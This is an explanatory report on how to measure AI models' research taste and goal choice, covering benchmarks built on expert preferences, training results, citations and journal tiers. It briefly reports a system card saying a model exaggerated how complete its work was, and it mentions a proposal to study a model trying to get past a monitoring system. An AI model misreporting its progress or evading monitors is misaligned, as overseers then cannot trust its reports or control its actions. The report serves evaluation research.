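The earlier papers largely determined the models' topics in that study. Zhong and colleagues tested a freer choice in IdeaTaste by having DeepSeek-V4-Flash write as many proposals about automated research as there were human papers on the subject from 2026. With no more specific topic assigned, the proposals covered 36 kinds of task, while the human papers covered 200. Giving the model a list of the field's most common tasks and methods raised the 36 to only 39.

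Assigning each agent a topic raised the number to 125, and letting agents read earlier proposals as well raised it to 192. The model could evidently write about most of the tasks that people study, but it seldom picked them unprompted. Wen and colleagues' research agents also converged on a few methods until a person gave each one a different direction. Assigning topics broadens what the agents work on, but it also means they only partly choose their own goals.

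## Can expert preference replace an answer key?

The alchemy game compared models with ordinary players, who had no special skill in choosing goals. For research, an evaluator can instead show experts two proposals, ask which is better, and count how often a model picks the same one.

Experts can be wrong, and two experts may disagree. The model's score can therefore be compared with the *human agreement rate*, which is how often one expert's preference matches another's. A model that matches an expert 60% of the time is doing badly if a second expert would match 90%, but well if the second expert would match only 55%.

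### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

*TASTE*, which Baig and colleagues published in August 2026, applies this method to research on AI safety. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read each one and worked out questions that might have prompted it. With some additions by hand, this produced 45 questions. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals per question, and several rounds of filtering, mostly by the model itself, cut each set of 80 to three.

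One question is how to anticipate attacks that the designers of a safety test did not think of. One proposed answer is to compare two versions of a model that tries to get past a monitoring system. One version knows only the system's rules, while the other has also seen records of its own earlier sessions inside the system.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, four to each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher) and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal.

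Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Discussion partners might agree only because one had given way, so they would be a poor check on each other. For proposals written for the same question, the agreement rates were:

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
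| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All ratings | 53% | 49% |

The rise from 53% to 68% that Baig and colleagues report therefore reflects both discussion and a filter for strong confidence. Discussion alone did not raise agreement. It may have helped where researchers were confident, since agreement there rose from 59% to 68%. But with only about 70 comparisons at each stage, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, so the increase could easily be chance.

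The final benchmark uses only strong-confidence scores given after the discussion, and it pairs two proposals only if the same researcher scored them at least two points apart. That left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Baig and colleagues capped each proposal at ten appearances, which reduced the set to 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. In 74 of the pairs, the two proposals answer different questions.

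Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. Baig and colleagues therefore took a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the researcher who supplied the label, and checked which was higher. The estimated agreement rate was 77%. In only 50 pairs had one other researcher scored both proposals, and for these the rate was 83%. Without the four most common proposals, it was about 70%.

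### What an agreement rate implies

Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each expert independently identifies it with probability *p*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

An agreement rate of 53% then means that each expert is right 62% of the time, while 68% agreement means each is right 80% of the time, and 77% agreement means each is right 87% of the time. Experts who agree only slightly more often than chance may therefore still know something. With 77% agreement, a perfect judge would match the labels 87% of the time, so a model could score above 77%. A model that scored 60% against those labels would be picking the better proposal about 64% of the time.

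This calculation fails if the experts make the same mistakes. Two experts who always preferred the proposal with the more detailed plan would agree every time, but if detail were unrelated to quality, they would be right only half the time. Baig and colleagues did not carry out the proposals to see which worked. *TastyBench* avoids expert labels by ranking papers on how quickly they gather citations.

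### How the models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Claude Fable 5 came first with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%. Most of the others scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 (51%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (48%), which are both very good at general agent tasks. Models released since July 2026 appear to have no published scores.

With only 92 pairs, these scores are imprecise. The 95% margin of error for a score of 60% is

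1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 92) = 0.10

or plus or minus 10 percentage points. The number of pairs needed for a margin of 5 points is

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.05² = 369

or about 370. Collecting the existing labels took roughly 90 hours of researchers' time, nearly an hour per pair, so 370 pairs would take about 360 hours at the same rate. Reusing the same proposals in more pairs would be cheaper but less informative, because one researcher's low opinion of one proposal could decide many pairs. This already happens to some extent in *TASTE*, so the true margin is probably wider than 10 points.

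Fable probably has some ability to predict what these researchers prefer, but its 60% score is weak evidence of this by itself. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average. The 74 pairs from different questions provide better evidence. On these, Fable scored 69% when it could see the questions and 61% when it couldn't, while Kimi K3 scored 66% with the questions and 65% without them. A model that guessed would reach 69% only about once in a thousand tries, although Baig and colleagues tested many models under several conditions, which makes one high score less surprising. Fable's overall score also rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer.

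On the 18 pairs from the same question, Fable scored 31% with the question visible and 47% without it. The instructions said not to judge proposals by how well they answered the question, but the models gave this as the main reason in 42% of their explanations for these pairs, compared with 5% for other pairs. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 points. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but the explanations suggest that the models judged who had followed instructions best instead of choosing between goals.

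Models also rated which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. Fable's preferences correlated strongly with its importance ratings (0.75), but the researchers' labels correlated only weakly with those ratings (0.23). Its novelty ratings correlated better with the labels (0.36) but only slightly with its own preferences (0.12). Fable could apparently recognise something the researchers valued without giving it much weight. An agreement score can't show whether this is poor judgement or a reasonable difference in priorities.

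In their main test, Baig and colleagues asked models to predict a particular researcher's score. When they asked for the models' own opinions instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% while Fable stayed at 60%, so which model comes first depends on how the question is worded.

The 17-point gap between Fable and the researchers is also less certain than it looks. Without the four most common proposals, Fable scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, a difference that could be chance on 52 pairs. The researchers had also discussed the proposals with each other, while each model worked alone. Before the discussion the researchers scored 53%, but that score isn't directly comparable with Fable's because it includes the difficult pairs that the filters later removed.

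### The choices that the filters remove

After discussion, Baig and colleagues could make about 8,500 comparisons between proposals for different questions in which neither side had a tie. Only 135 passed the filters for strong confidence and a two-point gap. Where confidence was weak or medium, researchers agreed 49% to 51% of the time, so knowing one researcher's preference barely helped predict another's. *TASTE* tests the few choices that seemed clear to someone, and a model could do well on it without helping with the rest.

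A two-point gap also rules out any choice between a proposal that scored 4 and one that scored 5. The researchers gave only 20 fives in 1,071 ratings, so there were few excellent proposals. A senior researcher often must choose between good projects, and experts may agree least about those. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81% to 82% of the time on whether weaker grant applications deserved funding, but only 33% to 35% of the time on the top-scoring ones. Part of this difference comes from where the study set the funding cutoff, since reviewers' actual scores were further apart for the weaker applications.

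Baig and colleagues chose the confidence and score filters after checking that they raised agreement in the same data. Agreement on new pairs could therefore be lower than 77%. Most of the 92 labels also come from two of the ten researchers, who supplied 38 and 27, while four supplied none. For 16 pairs, most of the comparison scores from other researchers favoured the proposal labelled as worse, so a model would lose points for agreeing with the majority.

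All the proposals came from Claude Opus 4.6, and the filtering favoured those that resembled the human ones, which Baig and colleagues say improved quality but reduced novelty. So a model might be good at ranking Claude's ideas and still fail to recognise an unusual idea from a person. In December 2025, the team entered two proposals from an earlier system in the real selection for the fellowship. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. AI-written proposals can evidently pass as human, but two entries can't show whether judging them requires the same skill as judging human ones.

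### Disagreement among reviewers

Conference reviewers also disagree a lot. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent 882 papers to two separate committees without telling the reviewers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of the papers, or 23%.

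The two committees therefore agreed on 77% of papers, the same figure as for *TASTE*. But most papers get rejected, so two committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have agreed on 65%, compared with 50% for random guessing in *TASTE*. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.35 for the conference and 0.54 for *TASTE*. The filtered pairs in *TASTE* are easier to agree on than an ordinary set of submissions.

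When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, one would have rejected about half of those the other accepted. The result was similar in 2014, when the conference first ran the experiment. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) note in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that random committees would have agreed on about 23.5% of accepted papers, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

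The committees agreed much less about which papers to highlight. In 2021, 89% of the papers one committee picked for talks and other special attention were missing from the other's list, which is only slightly better than random selection. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that choosing papers to highlight may be more subjective, because committees also consider things like how many people will be interested.

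Many of these disagreements were over borderline papers. The organisers asked committee leaders about papers on which the two committees had split. In 48% of the answers, the respondent thought the paper could have gone either way. In 45%, they stood by the original decision, and in only 7% did they think the other committee was right. Even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time when they ranked their joint papers by merit.

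Grant reviewers judge work before anyone has done it, which is closer to choosing a goal. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications and not from the reviewers or chance. For a single reviewer, it was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the scores of *k* reviewers raises a reliability of *r* to

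*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

At the best of these funders, where *r* is 0.29, the average score from four reviewers would have a reliability of 0.62, and the average from eight would have 0.77. At the worst, 14 reviewers would be needed to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Each label in *TASTE* comes from one researcher, so averaging several people's scores would probably make the labels more stable, but it would also hide real differences in what they value.

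Baig and colleagues recommend that researchers in future studies judge proposals in their own specialities, but this might not raise agreement. Hesselberg and colleagues expected hand-picked specialists to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed about 15% more. Funders did not assign reviewers at random, so the specialists may have received harder cases. They may also have noticed problems that the others missed, in which case their judgements could be better despite the disagreement.

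Expert reviewers sometimes agree closely. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among reviewers for a European research funding scheme, even before they discussed the applications. The study suggests this may be partly because most of the applications were good. Reviewers who give nearly every application a high score will have similar scores, but they may still disagree about which one is best.

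### Discussion and conformity

Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements from the recorded conversations by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct both kinds of error. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work in new situations, which an experiment might settle. In 21%, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality, and they could resolve these disagreements only if one of them changed priorities.

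A group can also reach agreement by adopting a standard that outsiders don't share. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health and divided them into four panels. The panels assessed applications from the same set of 25, following the agency's usual procedure. After discussion, agreement rose within panels but fell between them.

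*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them. Pier and colleagues attribute part of this pattern to panels discussing what the scores meant, with each panel developing its own idea of, say, an "outstanding" application. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only four panels, but an evaluator who had measured agreement only within panels would have thought that discussion worked very well.

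Baig and colleagues avoided this mistake by checking each researcher against the other pair. They also tested whether discussion did more than average out two people's errors. Averaging the partners' original scores gave 57% agreement with the other pair, compared with 68% for strong-confidence ratings after discussion. They conclude that discussion added something new. That may be right, but the averaged figure comes from only 44 comparisons, and agreement across all ratings fell slightly after discussion, as it did between the grant panels.

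### The case for using agreement anyway

Baig and colleagues defend agreement as the best available measure for work that nobody can easily verify. If human judgement must be the ground truth, and people often disagree, it makes sense to look for cases where they agree. A model that predicted experts' preferences well could also save them time by giving early feedback on proposals, even if the experts were sometimes wrong.

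This is a good reason to use *TASTE* as a test of basic competence. When a researcher is confident that one proposal is much better and others usually agree, a model that can't tell them apart probably isn't ready to choose research projects on its own. A high score would be harder to interpret, because it could come from good judgement or from learning the tastes of the two people who supplied most of the labels. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' earlier ratings, the models often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

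A model with good judgement in safety research might still lack it in other fields. Developers can cheaply train models to choose experiments when a score comes back quickly, as it did for Wen and colleagues' agents, but nobody knows how well that skill carries over to research without such a score. It may not carry over easily, since the strongest recent models did not clearly do better than chance on *TASTE*, though the benchmark is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

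Whether judgement is specific to a field also affects what a benchmark like this would be used for. If it is specific, training that improves a model's *TASTE* score would mainly help safety research. If it is general, the same training would also help developers choose experiments that make AI more capable. An evaluator could investigate this by collecting expert preferences in several fields, training a model on some of the fields and testing it on the others.

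## Can later results replace an answer key?

Nobody carried out the proposals that Baig and colleagues collected, so the researchers who ranked them could all have been wrong about which would work. An evaluator can instead score an agent's choice by its later results. This score is more informative when the results closely reflect the purpose of the choice, and when someone finds out what the other options would have produced.

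### Choosing data and then training on it

In *DataSense-Bench* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), agents choose data for training a small language model, Qwen3-4B. The agent receives a pool of trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an AI system working through a task, and picks five non-overlapping groups of equal size. It ranks the groups by how well it expects the small model to do after training on each. The researchers then measure the results directly by training a fresh copy of the model on each group and testing it.

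The agent has four hours and one powerful graphics processor. It can read the data, write analysis programs and run the untrained model, but it can't train anything or see the test tasks. It commits to its ranking before any training starts. Every group goes through the same training procedure, so an agent gets no advantage from being a better engineer.

The benchmark has two versions. One trains the small model to use software tools, with 50 trajectories per group, and tests it on BFCL. The other trains it to do command-line work, with 1,000 trajectories per group, and tests it on TBLite. Training on randomly chosen data raised the model's score from 31.67% to 34.75% on BFCL and from 4.05% to 11.55% on TBLite. The table gives averages over three runs for the six agents that tried both versions. "Gain" is how many points higher the model scored when trained on the agent's first-ranked group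 than when trained on random data. The rank correlation is 1 if the agent predicted the order of its groups perfectly and −1 if it predicted the exact reverse.

| Agent | BFCL gain | BFCL rank correlation | Best group ranked first | TBLite gain | TBLite rank correlation | Best group ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.78 | 0.65 | 1 of 3 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.74 | 0.83 | 3 of 3 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 1 of 3 |
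| Kimi K3 | 1.54 | 0.02 | 1 of 3 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 1 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.19 | 0.77 | 0 of 3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 1 of 3 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.35 | −0.27 | 1 of 3 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0 of 3 |

The gains are small. Four more agents tried the command-line version, and two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did worse than random selection. Across all ten agents, the best group was ranked first in 6 of 30 runs, the 20% expected from guessing among five. GPT-6 Astra looks much better on tool use, where it picked the best group every time. Guessing would achieve this once in 125 attempts, but with six agents trying, there was about a 5% chance that at least one would do so by luck.

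Chance also makes the gains hard to interpret. Fable 5.1's first-ranked groups beat random data by 0.95 points on TBLite, but the standard error of their average score is about 1.2 points because scores varied so much between runs. Some rankings may look wrong only because the groups were too close in value for the test to separate. The agents may still know something about data, but the experiment shows that any skill they have is too small or too inconsistent to rely on.

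The agents' reasons for their choices often conflicted. Most agents measured how unlikely each trajectory was under the untrained model. In one run DeepSeek V4 Pro preferred the less likely trajectories and also penalized faulty formatting, while Kimi K3 preferred the more likely ones. Even the same agent changed its rule from run to run. An expert reading the two plans might find either convincing, so it is useful to have a test that doesn't depend on how convincing a plan sounds.

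Zhang and colleagues train on all five groups, so they can estimate selection regret using results for the alternatives, which evaluators usually never see. On TBLite, Fable 5's third-ranked group scored 13.40 on average and its first-ranked group 11.00, so its average regret was at least 2.4 points. Some of this is luck, since the highest of five noisy scores tends to be too high. The pool may also have contained a much better group that the agent never put together, which the regret calculation leaves out.

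People had still decided that the small model should get better at tool use or command-line work. The agents chose a subgoal whose value becomes clear after one round of training.

### Research sessions that went off course

Trying every option would be too expensive for an evaluator in most research choices, so the next-step test in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses 129 detours from past sessions. In those sessions, from January to March 2026, the company's researchers were working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. A separate Claude acted as the judge. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's next step to the researcher's 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

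These figures are easy to misread because of how the moments were selected. Suppose the evidence in a session gives an 80% chance that crashes come from faulty memory and a 20% chance that they come from a wrong setting. A sensible researcher checks the memory first. In one out of five such sessions, the setting is to blame, so the check is a detour and the session may end up in the test. A model that always bet on the less likely cause would win every comparison of this kind, and its poor judgement would show only in the sessions that went well.

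Anthropic did run the test on sessions that went well. At 127 moments when the human's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. To combine the two results, we need to know how often each kind of moment occurs. If a share *d* of all moments are detours and the rest are strong moves, then

overall win rate = 0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*)

This equals 50% when *d* = 0.30 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.68, so Mythos Preview would match the researchers overall only if they went off course at about 68% of their decisions. It would win 42% of comparisons if they did so half the time, and 31% if they did so a quarter of the time. Skilled researchers probably choose badly much less than two-thirds of the time, so Mythos Preview's judgement was probably still worse than theirs. This calculation is rough because the 20% describes the models in general and many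 real decisions are neither detours nor strong moves.

The test is better suited to comparing models with one another, which is how Anthropic uses it. The 13-point rise from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview would have a standard error of about 6 points if the models had been tested on different moments. They were tested on the same ones, so the error is probably smaller and some improvement is likely. But a model can also raise its score on this set by proposing unusual steps more often, and Anthropic doesn't give separate scores for each model on the strong moments, where doing so would lower its score.

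### What a hindsight judge can see

A *hindsight judge* is a person or model that rates a decision after seeing how the work turned out. Anthropic's judge could see where the researcher's step led, but it had to imagine the result of the model's proposed step, which nobody had taken. Research plans often fail for reasons that appear only when someone tries them, so this comparison may favor the model on the detours, where the judge can see that the human's plan failed but can't see whether the model's would have.

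Hindsight can distort the strong moments in the opposite direction. Once the judge has seen that the researcher's step worked, it may rate the step highly for that reason alone, even if the model's proposal would have worked just as well. Both distortions could be present, which would make the 64% too high and the 20% too low.

The judge is also a Claude model, so it might favour proposals that resemble what it would have written. Anthropic ran the second set of moments to check for this. A judge that just liked Claude's proposals would have preferred them on both sets, so the 20% rules out a strong bias but not a weaker one. Anthropic doesn't report how often human judges would have agreed with the verdicts. Having people, or another developer's model, judge a sample of the same moments would be an easy way to check.

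Anthropic also had a model that could see the entire session write an ideal next step, and Anthropic treats that step's score as a practical ceiling. The ceiling is useful because proposals made without hindsight shouldn't be expected to win every time. Judging the ideal step is still difficult, though, because nobody tried it either.

### Incidents with a known cause

Anthropic does not appear to have repeated the next-step test publicly for its later models. The closest measurement in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released in September, is an internal test called CoBench. The model receives a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs, documents and internal messages from a past date and must identify the cause of a technical problem. Engineers later solved each problem, and a grading model compares the tested model's answer with the cause they found.

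Later results make a much better answer key here. A crash has the same cause no matter what anyone proposes, so the grader doesn't have to imagine what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. The key doesn't depend on taste, though it may occasionally be wrong if the engineers fixed a problem without fully understanding it.

Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 fell short of that. It also scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, even though Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. One possible reason, according to Anthropic, is that Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations with the same budget. If so, part of the difference between the two models comes from how they judge when to stop rather than how well they can diagnose faults.

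CoBench does not test whether a model can choose which problem to work on, because the model investigates whatever the engineers investigated. If an engineer rightly ignored a harmless fault to work on something more important, the benchmark would have no question about that fault.

### Citations as a delayed verdict

For published research, the most plentiful record of later results is the number of times other papers cite it. *TastyBench* measures how fast citations arrive. Its creators took 200 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers. They narrowed these to 38 that proposed new algorithms for mathematics, coding and reasoning, and fitted a straight line to each paper's citations over its first 15 months:

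citations after *t* months = *a* + *bt*

The slope *b* is the paper's citation velocity. A language model summarized each paper's core idea in one paragraph, leaving out the results. The models under test then compared the summaries in pairs and picked the project they would recommend. *TastyBench* turned these choices into a ranking and calculated its correlation with the ranking by citation velocity.

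Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly. Telling them that only citation speed mattered didn't help, and giving them longer technical summaries of 25 of the papers didn't help much. Gemini reached a correlation of 0.525 only when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss how well the method worked. With 38 papers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.3 to be distinguishable from chance, so the test would miss a modest amount of skill. *TastyBench* also has no human scores, so people might do no better.

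In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of evidence on a far larger scale and got very different results. They built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matching papers from the same field and period where one had significantly more citations. They trained models to read the two titles and abstracts and pick the more cited paper. An answer counts as correct only if the model picks that paper in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

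The best trained model, called a Scientific Judge, scored 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training, and with only 1,000 pairs, that difference is too small to show which model is better. The Scientific Judge also scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. So both the trained model and a strong general model can predict citations well.

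The difference from *TastyBench*'s results probably has more to do with the tests than with the models. Abstracts usually report results, so the ones given to the models in Tong and colleagues' test often showed that the work had succeeded. The paired papers also differed clearly in citations and could come from quite different parts of a field, whereas *TastyBench* compared projects on one narrow topic. Choosing a research project is harder because the results don't exist yet and the options may all concern the same subject.

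### Fashion, reputation and survivors

The standard objection to citations is that they depend on things other than good judgement. A paper from a famous laboratory gets more readers, and a mediocre paper on a popular subject may get more citations than an excellent one on a neglected subject. A model trained on citations could learn to recognise popular topics and the habits of successful groups.

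Tong and colleagues tested part of this objection. They compared papers linked to the same professor in the same quarter and subfield, and separately compared papers on closely matched topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points. Author reputation and broad topic therefore can't explain all of what the models learned, although the models may still have learned which techniques were in fashion within a topic. Tong and colleagues also acknowledge that some important papers get few citations at first.

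Tong and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether judgement carries over between fields, which matters for any benchmark that covers only one. They trained a version of the same model on computer science papers alone. It improved in mathematics, physics and other fields too, by about a third to a half as much as the version trained on everything. Some of the shortfall may come from its smaller training set. What attracts citations therefore seems to be partly shared between fields and partly specific to each.

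Tong and colleagues then used a small Scientific Judge to train other models to propose research ideas. Three language models compared each trained model's proposals with those it produced before training, but nobody carried out the ideas. For the larger trained model, the new proposals were preferred 81.5% of the time. When they repeated the training with an ordinary small model that had never learned from citations as the judge, the figure was still 73.0%. Much of the improvement therefore did not depend on the judge having learned from citations, perhaps because the trained model learned to write proposals that language models prefer.

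Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to citations for another reason. Citations build up over years and depend on where a paper appeared, and an editor deciding whether an idea deserves attention can see none of this. They used journal standing instead. They sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers, reduced each paper to its research question and theoretical framing, and trained models to predict the tier of the journal that published it. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

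The best trained model for each field was right between 55.0% of the time, in public administration, and 85.5%, in psychology. In management, where Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, the results were:

| Who predicted the tier | Correct |
|---|---|
| Best trained model (Qwen3-4B) | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of the experts, leaving out ties | 41.6% |
| Individual experts, on average | 36.2% |
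| Eleven leading general models, on average | 31.1% |

The tiny model's advantage over the people who run the journals may reflect familiarity with the task rather than better taste. The model was trained on about 4,500 labelled examples of exactly this task, while each expert rated eight papers using their own idea of where each tier begins. The experts agreed moderately well on the order of the papers but hardly at all on the tiers.

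The general models had a similar problem. Six of the eleven never put a paper in the bottom tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of papers in one tier. When Gong and colleagues asked models to compare two papers directly, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time and a trained version of GPT-4.1 was right 84.3% of the time. The trained model's advantage is much smaller when models don't have to guess where the tier boundaries lie. Direct comparison is the relevant test for choosing a goal, because an agent deciding between two projects only needs to know which is better.

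Journal tiers also record the decisions of editors and reviewers more than results. They still measure expert preference, combined over thousands of decisions, and they keep any bias that a field shares. The standard also changes over time. A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 put too many recent management papers in the top tier and scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer papers.

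All three tests use only published work. Projects that failed or were abandoned early left no paper to compare. Avoiding such projects is a large part of choosing well, and a model could rank published papers perfectly without being able to recognise an idea that will never work.

### Will judgement improve like other abilities?

Anthropic offers two readings of its evidence. The first is that research taste is like other abilities that AI systems lacked for a while and then acquired, such as explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles, and that the rise in next-step scores is an early sign of this. The second is that more computing power and data can't produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, so progress will stall until somebody finds a new method. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because every ability it can measure has so far kept improving.

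That argument is weaker for choosing goals than for writing code, because Anthropic has few measurements of how well models choose goals. The main one is the next-step test, and the newest model in its published results dates from April 2026. "Every ability it can measure" may therefore not include choosing goals.

Results from the trained models give the optimistic reading some support. Tong and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with more training data and larger models, from 61.9% at 1.5 billion parameters to 81.5% at 32 billion. Present methods can therefore teach at least a crude form of judgement, within one family of models, when somebody supplies enough labels.

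General progress in AI has not improved results equally on every test. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 predicted journal tiers correctly only 30.9% of the time across the eight fields, and reasoning at length did not improve its accuracy. In *DataSense-Bench*, Opus 5 barely beat random selection on command-line data. These tests have faults, but they suggest that a model can become much more capable without getting much better at predicting which choice will turn out well.

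Researchers also disagree about which training method suits judgement. Gong and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with written reasoning reached 40.3% in management, well below direct training on examples. They suggest that taste is hard to put into words. Tong and colleagues got good results from reinforcement learning with written reasoning. Their task was to choose between two papers, which may be easier to reason about than assigning one of four tiers, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

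Anthropic's staff still reported problems with the models' judgement in the autumn. The September system card says that Mythos 5.1 sometimes kept trying actions that weren't working and exaggerated how complete its work was. Biologists who tested it found that it extended whatever plan they gave it instead of challenging it, so weak questions led to weak answers. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes the next system card as describing "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the novelty of a small variation on existing work. These reports are impressions from use and include no score that would show how fast the problem is shrinking.

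Progress in AI may speed up even if AI systems don't get better at choosing goals and judging when work is sufficient. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and concluded that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, which researchers use mainly as an assistant while still directing the work. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR found AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

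The 1.9 figure doesn't settle the disagreement about judgement, because it is equally compatible with models that choose goals better every month and with models that choose no better than before but let the same people try many more of their own ideas. The index behind the figure also covers tasks that are easy to verify, and METR warns that it may overstate the real improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes.

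## How would one build a test of goal choice?

An evaluator has to vary the choice of goal while holding the purpose, the budget and the quality of the work fixed. Otherwise, the test can't distinguish an AI system that chooses better goals from one that speeds up work on people's own ideas. Parts of such a test already exist, mostly in machine learning, where an experiment can take hours instead of years and produces a numerical result.

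### Setting up the choice

The evaluator first states whose values count. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) lists information gain, relevance to a mission, risk and cost among the criteria for choosing a research question, and warns that such criteria can conflict. If the instructions only ask for the best project, the agent has to guess which criterion the evaluator cares about, and its score will partly measure how well it guessed. For a software project, the instructions might say that the aim is to save as much working time as possible over the next year, with an hour of a maintainer's time counting as three hours of a user's.

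A test can have the agent choose from a menu or propose its own goal. With a menu of four or sixteen projects, the evaluator can find out what each is worth, but learns only whether the agent recognises a good goal, not whether it could think of one. If the agent proposes its own goal, the evaluator can't know the value of the best one available, because nobody can list everything the agent might have proposed. One compromise is to collect proposals from several agents and people, merge the duplicates, and have everyone choose from the combined list. This can show whether an agent that writes good proposals also chooses well.

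Every agent should have the same budget and the same information, because information can matter more than the model. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings, such as training a small language model or making one run faster. They asked language models to predict how much each proposed change would help. In one setting, where they compared 13 models, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 when the models saw no earlier experiments, and from 0.64 to 0.90 when they did. Even the weakest model that saw them did better than the strongest model that didn't.

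The agent then commits to its choice before any work begins, as Zhang and colleagues required when agents picked training data in *DataSense-Bench*. Otherwise it could start three projects, see which went well, and name that one as its choice. Trying several projects first is often sensible, but it is a different skill, which the evaluator can test separately by recording each later change of goal. The evaluator also learns more from a ranking of the whole menu than from a single choice.

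### Valuing the rejected projects

The most reliable way to value the rejected projects is to carry out all of them. Wang, Liu and colleagues did this for every experiment in their collection, using 171,862 hours on H100 graphics processors, or about $516,000 at the $3 an hour they assume. But an evaluator can reuse the recorded results to test any number of models, and having Claude Opus 5 assess 16 proposed experiments costs only about $6.

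Evaluators can save work by carrying out only the chosen project and a random sample of the rejected ones. This gives an unbiased estimate of the menu's average value, which is enough to test whether the agent chooses better than chance. It provides much less information about the best project, since a random sample of 10 from 100 rejected projects has only a 10% chance of including the best of them. The sample must be random because an evaluator who carries out only the most promising rejected projects will probably overestimate the average and make the agent look worse than it is.

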